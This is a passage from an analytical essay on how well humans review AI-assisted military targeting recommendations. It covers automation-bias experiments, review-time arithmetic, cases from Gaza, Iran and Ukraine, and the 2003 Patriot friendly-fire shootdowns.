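It also matters why a reviewer misses errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an objection. The usual measure of the first is

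d′ = z(share of wrong nominations stopped) − z(share of valid nominations rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The independent reviewer scores about 2.5 and the deferential one about 1.5, so the deferential reviewer is worse at spotting errors as well as slower to object. Suppose her commander tells her to object more often, and she does so until she also rejects 45 valid targets. Under the theory's standard assumptions, she would then stop about 44 of the 100 wrong nominations, still far short of 80. Closing the rest of the gap would take better evidence, more skill or more time.

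### Two earlier experiments with volunteers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, conducted in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training.

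Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the cases where they received advice. That figure includes cases where the advice matched their first answer, so people whose adviser disagreed with them must have switched more often. Among people advised by AI, the likelihood of switching was about 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent among those with more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident.

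Switching also varied with skill at the task. People who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Some of these switches corrected participants' own errors, so the curve shows how readily people with different backgrounds change their minds, but is only indirect evidence of how often they trust a machine too much. Participants also switched after advice from humans. When they heard that the adviser had extensive testing and training, they switched more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm.

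*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much stronger deference. The researchers ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and then with 423 people online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images flash past, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its own assessment, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but its answers were in fact random.

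When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before the advice to 53.8 per cent in the trials where the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which suggests that they took the stakes seriously.

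It is debatable how much of this was irrational. Participants felt unsure of their first answers, could not look at the symbol again, and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It makes sense to listen to an adviser you think is competent when you are close to guessing. The participants' mistake was to believe the robot was competent without evidence. Holbrook and colleagues did not compare the robot with a human adviser, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have deferred as much to a confident stranger.

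### Cadets and serving soldiers

More recent studies of people with military training have found less deference. Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier public sample who had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public group 18.2 per cent in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

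The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when told that it had been tested extensively and 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested, while the young civilians barely responded to this information. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to the cadets.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training made the difference. West Point selects its students, and the cadets knew more about AI than the civilians. The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The study measured only commission errors, because participants never had to notice something the adviser had failed to mention.

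Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials for both groups. That number is hard to interpret because they counted a trial as aversion if the advice was correct and the participant did not switch. This seems to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already correct.

In an Australian experiment, labels in the style of target-recognition software had no statistically significant effect on officer cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports that 81 cadets took part in 2024, acting as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of a person approaching with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong labels, and some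 had none. The finding held both in clear video and in a second round with dimmer, blurrier images.

In the first set of clips, cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when an unusually shaped camera replaced the rifle, yet correct labels did not measurably help them. It is as plausible to call this under-reliance on the labels as independence from them. The result also has simpler explanations, since the instructors had warned participants that labels could be wrong and most of the clips were easy to judge by eye. Only 27 cadets took part in the blurred round, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect there. Participants in that round were more likely to say that wrong labels had affected them negatively.

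The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a replica of a decision support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

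That result seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever software proposes, although Shereshevsky stresses that it comes from a single study with clear limitations. The study compared approval rates by the source of the recommendation, so it doesn't show how many bad nominations these soldiers would have caught. A group that approves fewer of the machine's strikes may still reject the wrong ones. People also tend to be more careful when they know researchers are watching.

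The experiments may conflict because they asked people for different kinds of judgement. Holbrook's volunteers had to answer a factual question they could no longer check, the Australian cadets could mostly rely on what they saw, and the Israeli soldiers had to decide whether a strike was worth the civilian harm. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality, even when they agreed with its advice. Perhaps people defer to machines when identifying an object but resist their advice on whether to kill. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly. If it is right, soldiers' moral caution would do little to prevent a strike on a truck mislabelled as a launcher, because they would be reasoning from a false fact.

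### How well a volunteer at a screen stands in for a crew

Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military target identification. Experiments with volunteers can show that a tendency exists and which conditions strengthen it, but a reversal rate of 67 per cent among online participants is not an estimate for a targeting cell. *AI, Take the Wheel* points out that tests of crowdworkers on unfamiliar tasks reveal little about how experts use AI in work they have practised. A trained analyst knows what launchers look like, can replay the video, and may have learned where her software tends to fail.

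Studies of other professions suggest that expertise reduces deference without eliminating it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The system was simulated, and its error rate was unusually high.

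Other studies show the same pattern, usually with smaller effects. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), practising tutors who saw only the AI's label gave a wrong answer on 66 per cent of the questions where the AI was wrong, compared with about 76 per cent for online volunteers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered the accuracy of people reading medical images by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. The tool's net effect therefore depends heavily on how often it is right.

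A ranking can influence experts even without a recommendation. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint search before showing them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. A targeting officer with a ranked list could likewise give the lower entries less scrutiny simply because of their position.

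Real crews also work under conditions that experiments rarely reproduce, such as fatigue. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that automatic cues did not improve the performance of alert participants and that fatigue made people more confident in their false alarms. Crews also follow procedures that other people wrote. According to Horowitz and Kahn, organisational practice already favoured the automated settings before the fatal Patriot missile accidents of 2003. An operator who follows an order to trust the machine may have no personal bias. But soldiers who expect to answer for a strike may check it more carefully than volunteers in an experiment would.

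The effect of current language models is less certain. The aircraft task and the Australian labels gave people brief verdicts, whereas a chatbot can produce several fluent paragraphs supporting a mistake. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when using a state-of-the-art language model. Fluent prose plausibly makes people defer more than a bare label does, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

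### Which remedies work

Asking reviewers to judge before they see the machine's answer may well help, but it is clearly not enough. In experiments by Horowitz and Kahn and by Holbrook and colleagues, all the volunteers did this, and many still abandoned their first answers. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the results don't show whether the step helped. Holbrook and colleagues cite more positive evidence from an experiment on planning healthy meals, where measures that forced people to think more analytically reduced overtrust.

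In targeting, an analyst could watch a truck and write down what she thinks it is before the software shows its label. This would not work for detection, because the yellow box the software draws around the truck is often why she looks at it. A written first judgement also lets a supervisor see how often she disagreed with the software and which disagreements changed the outcome.

The evidence on showing people the machine's uncertainty is mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), confidence levels helped users rely on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, but people still tended to follow it when it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that when a model was wrong, the odds of a correct answer were significantly lower, by about 30 per cent, for raters who saw its judgement and confidence than for raters with no help. Raters who saw the model's judgement, evidence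 and reasoning had less than half the odds of the unassisted group, and those who also saw its confidence had roughly half.

Explanations can thus make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. The Israeli soldiers became more willing to accept the software's recommendations when they had more detail. Whether that is good or dangerous depends on whether the recommendations are sound. A confidence score at least has a clear test, which is whether about 90 per cent of the targets marked 90 per cent likely to be launchers turn out to be launchers. If nobody has checked that, the score may do more harm than good.

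*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting known errors among the real nominations and tracking how many a reviewer catches, which approval rates cannot show. With 20 planted errors, the independent reviewer in the example would catch about 16 and the deferential one about 4, so even a short test would usually tell them apart. To test for omission errors, trainers could take a video of a known launcher, remove the box the software drew around it, and see whether the analyst finds the launcher.

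Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Reliable software can therefore leave its users poorly prepared for its rare mistakes. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes planted errors without testing them, and they carry risks in a live targeting system. They must look enough like real mistakes that reviewers don't learn to spot them, and a reliable safeguard must keep any that reviewers miss from reaching a weapon.

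Training has better support, though it is unclear which part of it works. The West Point cadets did well, but their courses covered both AI and military judgement, and they differed from the civilians in other ways. The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found suggests that a brief introduction to AI could even backfire by giving people some confidence but little understanding. Simple warnings seem to help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that they reduced how much people adopted an AI system's bias. Yet Holbrook's participants heard such a warning from the robot itself and still deferred. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) concludes that training and confidence scores both appear to have inconsistent benefits. Practice on the specific software, with feedback on its actual failures, seems more promising than a general lecture on AI.

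The value of a second reviewer depends mostly on whether that person is independent. Suppose two people review the 1,000 nominations separately, either can stop a strike, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two independent reviewers would let through 4 of the 100 wrong nominations but would also reject about 88 valid ones. Two deferential reviewers would let through 64 wrong ones, and 6.8 per cent of the strikes they approved would be wrong, nearly three times the error rate of a single independent reviewer.

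Real pairs would probably do worse than this, because both people see the same blurry video and tend to make the same mistakes. If the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the target, she could defer to him or her as well as to the machine. The West Point cadets were about as likely to switch their answers for a human analyst as for an algorithm, so hiding the first reviewer's decision may matter as much as hiding the software's recommendation.

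## Review time when targets arrive faster than people can check them

A second reviewer, a written first judgement and a test with planted errors all take staff time. The law sets no minimum review time, so when targets arrive faster than staff can check them, someone has to choose between spending less time on each one and attacking fewer targets.

### Load and backlog

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, reduces the problem to three quantities: the number of targets that arrive per hour (λ), the number of reviewers on duty (c), and the number of checks one reviewer can complete per hour (μ). Together they give the load:

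load = λ / (cμ)

Suppose two officers receive 10 nominations an hour and a proper check takes 15 minutes. Together they can complete 8 checks an hour, so the load, meaning arrivals divided by capacity, is 10/8, or 1.25. A backlog grows whenever the load is above 1, and here it grows by 2 targets an hour, reaching 48 after 24 hours. Adding reviewers, shortening checks, reducing the number of targets or handing some approvals to someone else would stop the growth. Most of these need a superior's permission, but an officer can shorten her own checks without telling anyone. If an overloaded staff doesn't deliberately choose a remedy, its checks will therefore probably get shorter.

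A load just below 1 also causes long delays, because targets do not arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and checks of varying length, the average time from arrival to decision is the average check time divided by (1 − load). If checks average 15 minutes, the average time to a decision is 30 minutes at a load of 0.5 and two and a half hours at 0.9. A mobile rocket launcher could have moved away by then. A staff that wants to decide quickly without rushing needs reviewers who are idle for part of the day, but their positions are easy to cut in peacetime to save money.

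Review happens in stages, and the slowest stage limits how many strikes the staff can review. If 20 analysts can confirm 80 labels an hour but the only lawyer on duty can assess 6 strikes an hour, the staff can properly review only 6 strikes an hour. Faster detection software would lengthen the lawyer's queue without raising that rate.

### Twelve thousand detections a week

The arrival rate used here comes from Ukraine's Avengers platform, which makes 12,000 detections a week according to the Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine uses AI tools to identify Russian equipment* (2024) dates the figure to 23 September 2024. The ministry has not said how many people review the detections, so the staffing below is invented.

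Twenty reviewers who each work 40 hours a week have 800 hours between them, or 4 minutes for each of the week's 12,000 detections. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the work needs 3,000 hours, or 75 reviewers. Twenty reviewers would have 3.75 times as much work as they could do, and 8,800 detections a week would go unchecked. Even 75 reviewers would have no spare time, so if their hours were spread evenly over the week and half the detections came during a two-day offensive, they would have 1.75 times as much work as they could do on those days.

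This calculation greatly overstates the problem, because most detections never become strikes. Three drones may film the same tank, and other detections will be wrecks, vehicles out of range or trucks not worth a munition. If reviewers first spend 15 seconds on each detection and discard 95 per cent of them, that check takes 50 hours a week. The remaining 600 need 150 hours at 15 minutes each, so five reviewers could do all the work. Twenty reviewers could spend an hour and a quarter on each of the 600.

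A 15-second look is fairly safe for civilians if the reviewer can only discard a detection or pass it on for a longer check, but it is dangerous if it is the last check before a strike. If she wrongly discards a launcher, her own side bears the consequences. A tractor passed on by mistake still gets the longer check, which may save the farmer.

Newer Ukrainian figures do not show how many detections remain after such filtering. In August 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported that its software processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, but the first figure counts video streams rather than detections. Digital State UA, a government site, credits the wider battlefield system, DELTA, with helping to neutralise up to 2,000 enemy assets a day. That is up to 14,000 a week, more than Avengers was said to detect, so the two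 figures must count different things and their ratio would be meaningless.

### The first day of the Iran war

In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States struck 1,000 or more targets and Israel struck over 750, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*, citing military statements, put the American total at close to 2,000 by the fifth day. After the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* quotes a later total from the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Airwars calculates that the American campaign in Yemen in 2025 averaged a little under 20 targets a day.

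Estimates of how much the Maven Smart System contributed to this pace are mostly guesswork. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Airwars reports that the US military described the firepower as roughly double that of the first 24 hours of the 2003 Iraq war. Firepower and targets are different measures, though the gap is wide enough to make the tenfold claim look doubtful. Al-Monitor (2026) says only that one can assume Maven played a central role.

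War on the Rocks divides a day by 1,000 strikes to get "roughly eighty-six seconds per targeting decision". That would be correct only for a single reviewer who started work when the war began. Fifty reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have 72 minutes for each target. CSIS confirms that the first day's strikes also drew on targets already on file. The strikes followed what General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called "months and in some cases years" of planning, according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*.

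Earlier work on targets helps only if it is still accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation of the Minab school strike, the order for so many strikes at once left less time to finalise targets. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but before this war they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes. Some staff also expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why, and Palantir says that finding deficiencies in the intelligence is not its responsibility. Staff who believed Maven was checking the age of the records had less reason to spend their limited time checking it themselves.

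Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN report that some database records on Iranian targets were marked as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

The backlog that mattered at Minab was of old records waiting to be rechecked, and it had formed before anyone fired a missile. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 records had each needed four hours of work, 100 analysts working ten-hour days could have finished in four days. A delay might have lost the attackers the element of surprise, but the United States and Israel chose when to begin, and so how long the analysts had.

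### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Israel struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza between 7 October and mid-December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). That is roughly 320 a day, close to the later American average in Iran, though Gaza is a tiny fraction of Iran's size. Israel Hayom (2024), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the military exhausted its database of vetted targets and then turned to a new AI system to identify more. From then on, staff had to find and check new targets while the bombing continued.

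The best-known claim about review time comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system, Lavender, that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the person was male. Officers reportedly knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Confirming that the target is male would catch very few of those errors, because it does not distinguish male militants from male civilians. Another officer, quoted by Common Dreams, recalled that checks were more thorough at first.

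The Conversation relays a report that an Israeli intelligence office called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all". At 15 minutes each, 37,000 reviews would take 9,250 hours, which 100 people working ten-hour days could finish in under ten days. At five hours each, the same people would need about six months. Whether review was feasible therefore depends on what each review had to include and how fast the military wanted to strike.

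The queue does not seem to fully explain the officer's hurried reviews. In The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, the officer recalls doing "dozens" of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, sixty targets would take 20 minutes. Other duties may have filled the rest of the shift, but Abraham reports that the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* lists automation bias, pressure to produce many targets and fatigue as likely causes of such haste.

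Israel's military, the IDF (2024), rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, not a list of people whom its forces may attack. It restates its procedure, which involves an analyst, an approving officer and a commander, and adds that each strike requires its own assessment of the expected advantage and civilian harm. The IDF had earlier told the Guardian that analysts must conduct "independent examinations".

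The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing their own work. The Guardian's article does not corroborate it, because Abraham shared the same testimony with the newspaper. The military describes what its procedures require but gives no figure for how long reviews took. Both accounts could be partly true, since an officer can complete a required examination in 20 seconds if nobody specifies what it must include. Time-stamped records of who opened which files would settle much of the dispute, but Israel has not published any.

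### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of these systems reasonably reply that software gives people more time to think. Stanley argues that machines should process data quickly while a person applies context and legal intent. Cukor estimated that his analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data, so the potential gain looks very large.

Suppose a staff spends 100 minutes on each target, 97 gathering data and 3 analyzing it, and software cuts the gathering to 7 minutes. A commander with 100 staff hours available could use the time saved in several ways.

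| Use of the saved time | Gathering per target | Analysis per target | Targets processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 97 minutes | 3 minutes | 60 |
| All of it for analysis | 7 minutes | 93 minutes | 60 |
| Split between the two | 7 minutes | 13 minutes | 300 |
| All of it for more targets | 7 minutes | 3 minutes | 600 |

Public claims for Maven resemble the last row. CSIS cites an official who credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. In the army exercises that Probasco studied, about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000, and leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. If those 20 people did nothing but make decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The goal includes decisions to dismiss targets, which can be quick. Probasco specifies "high-quality" decisions,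 but the published account does not explain how anyone would measure quality.

Rudaw reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, compared targeting in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with targeting in the 2026 war. He said that in 2003, 50 to 100 analysts took six months to target 1,000 sites, while in 2026 one person did the equivalent in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that person would have had just under five minutes per site. The claim comes from a vendor with a product to promote, and "equivalent" may cover only assembling the list. The Jerusalem Post reports a similar claim by a former Israeli military leader, who said image recognition cut a week's work to 30 minutes. These figures don't show whether anyone spent longer on the judgements still left to people.

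Whether staff use the time AI saves to check targets or to strike more of them probably depends on what else limits the number of strikes. After the tenth day in Iran, American aircraft needed maintenance and their crews needed rest. A force that can carry out only 400 strikes a day gains little from nominating 5,000 targets, so its staff can spend the saved hours choosing and checking the 400. When aircraft and bombs are plentiful and targets are scarce, as in Gaza after the prepared target list ran out, every hour saved can produce another strike.

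Abraham quotes a 2021 book, by an officer he identifies as the commander of Israel's Unit 8200, that complains of a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. If targets were found faster but not approved faster, they would only pile up awaiting approval. The scholars Renic and Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), conclude that the AI targeting systems described in the press serve "target expansion, not refinement". The Israeli military told the Washington Post, in an article carried by NZ Herald, that its tools had if anything made the process more accurate and minimised collateral damage.

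Both could be right, because the error rate per strike can fall while total harm rises. If 10 of 100 strikes hit the wrong target, and better software halves that error rate but allows 1,000 strikes, 50 will hit the wrong target.

War on the Rocks warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. Software can do some of the questioning. After the disastrous Minab strike showed the need for more checks, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Someone still has to investigate each anomaly, which takes some of the time saved.

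### Ways to relieve an overloaded staff

The two officers who receive 10 nominations an hour could get their load down from 1.25 to about 0.83 in any of four ways.

| Response | What changes | What happens to the checks |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | A third officer joins them | Every target gets 15 minutes |
| Review graded by risk | Eight targets in ten get 5 minutes, the other two get 30 | The riskiest targets get twice as long as before |
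| Cap on tempo | They accept two nominations in three | Accepted targets get 15 minutes, and the rest wait or lapse |
| Delegation | Local commanders approve one target in three | Two-thirds get 15 minutes, and the rest get whatever the local commander can give |

Adding staff is the simplest way to gain review time, and a large military may need fewer people than talk of machine speed suggests. Ten hours of work on each of the 13,000 targets in Iran would have occupied about 340 people working ten-hour days. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. But few of them are trained to estimate civilian harm or advise on the law, and a force cannot train such people in the week before a war.

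The Pentagon had been cutting its civilian-harm staff. The Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning, so extra staff alone would not have guaranteed a review. Even a review might not have identified the school.

Grading targets by risk makes better use of scarce review time, if the grades are right. The Cipher Brief's essay on Ukraine would reserve individual human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and let supervised weapons handle incoming drones, where waiting for a person could lead to deaths. For strikes on the ground, though, staff have to estimate the risk before doing the check that would reveal it. A school that the database lists as a military facility could easily be put in the five-minute group. A sensible rule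 would therefore send targets with old or disputed records to the longer check, even if the strike appears low-risk.

That works only if doubts reach the people who do the sorting. At Minab, an analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. In July 2026, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) published a letter asking the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for reviewing a target after someone raises a concern.

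A cap on tempo protects review time without anyone having to predict which targets are risky, but some launchers will survive and may fire. That risk is easiest to accept at the start of a planned campaign, when the attacker sets the pace, and hardest under bombardment. Commanders could also cap the tempo of planned strikes but make an exception for targets that are about to attack.

Delegating approval is the quickest option to arrange, since an order can do it overnight. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians risked being killed, according to AAP's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, which cites the New York Times. Such an order adds approvers, and a local commander may know the ground better than headquarters does. But that commander may have several other urgent jobs and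 no lawyer or specialist in civilian harm. The backlog at headquarters will disappear whether or not anyone further down has time to check the targets.

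## Attacks whose human decision is made before launch

A commander who is short of reviewers can let other officers approve targets. With some weapons, she can also approve an attack within set limits instead of approving each target, so all her checks come before launch.

Before launch, the commander has to decide which types of target the weapon may attack, where and for how long it may look for them, what should make it stop early, and whether anyone can call it back. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College study, Deveraux (2026) proposes that staffs complete a checklist before using such weapons, covering flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time a weapon may operate without human contact. He argues that American policy explains how to develop autonomous weapons but gives commanders little guidance on when to use them.

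How well these limits work depends on how well the commander can predict what will happen within them, which is much easier with some weapons than with others.

### A weapon locked on to a chosen target

The easiest case is a drone or missile with terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the weapon to its target over the last stretch of flight. A person has already picked the target, as with the Ukrainian interceptor drone.

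Suppose an operator locks a drone on to a truck 600 metres away. She knows which truck it is, where it is and who is visible nearby. At 30 metres a second, the drone takes 20 seconds to arrive. In that time a child could walk up to the truck, the driver could pull into a crowded yard, or the software could lose the truck behind a wall and lock on to a similar one. If she still has video and a control link, she may be able to steer the drone away. But forces often want terminal guidance because jamming cuts the link near the target, and once the link is cut, the lock is her last decision. This is tolerable because her information is only seconds old when the drone hits.

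### Air defence that fires under supervision

The Phalanx gun on warships, the Aegis combat system and the Patriot missile battery can all select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes. The crew knows what it is protecting, which threats to expect and, ideally, which friendly aircraft are due, but not which object will appear next. After the crew switches the system on, a friendly aircraft's transponder can fail, an airliner can stray off course, or the radar can show something that is not there.

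Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience working with Patriot, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step.

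### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system's role was to stop ballistic missiles. It was not assigned to engage aircraft, but its batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew below saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio query used to identify friendly aircraft and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, and their missile killed both airmen instantly.

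According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved this attack. Almost everything that person relied on was faulty or missing. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and had no wider picture of the airspace.

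Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery's equipment with a missile. *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned them to "ready". On 2 April a Patriot battalion south of Baghdad saw what its system classified as an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley believes he meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries would then fire automatically. The batteries fired within seconds. An interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a bombing mission and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

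Accounts differ on what the radar detected. CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the US Navy, writes that Patriot misclassified White's aircraft as a missile. Hawley writes that interference between radars produced a false track, and that the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 when there was no missile to find. A closer look at the track might have revealed an aircraft if CNA is right. If Hawley is right, nobody chose the aircraft as a target, and to avoid the error the crew would have had to recognise that the tracked object did not exist.

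### What the reviews concluded

US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board of inquiry did not dispute that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes, along with the broad criteria, the missing communications and codes, and the planning of aircraft routes. It also blamed training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

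Central Command found that two batteries had misidentified the F/A-18 and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the published summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers the board's reasoning hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. CNA is more critical of the officer, who gave the order without examining the track.

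The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack that never came. The board also found that the friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defence units did not reliably share what they knew. It recommended more operator control.

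Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. Two of its 11 engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, but only about one sortie in 20,000 ended in such a hit. Scharre points out that even a very rare error becomes likely if a system has enough opportunities to make it.

### Whether a veto is real control

The Patriot system that shot down the Tornado could not fire without its crew's approval, and the crew still made the wrong decision. If they had only been able to veto a launch, they would have seen the same symbol, received no transponder reply and had the same minute to decide, so they would probably have let the missile launch.

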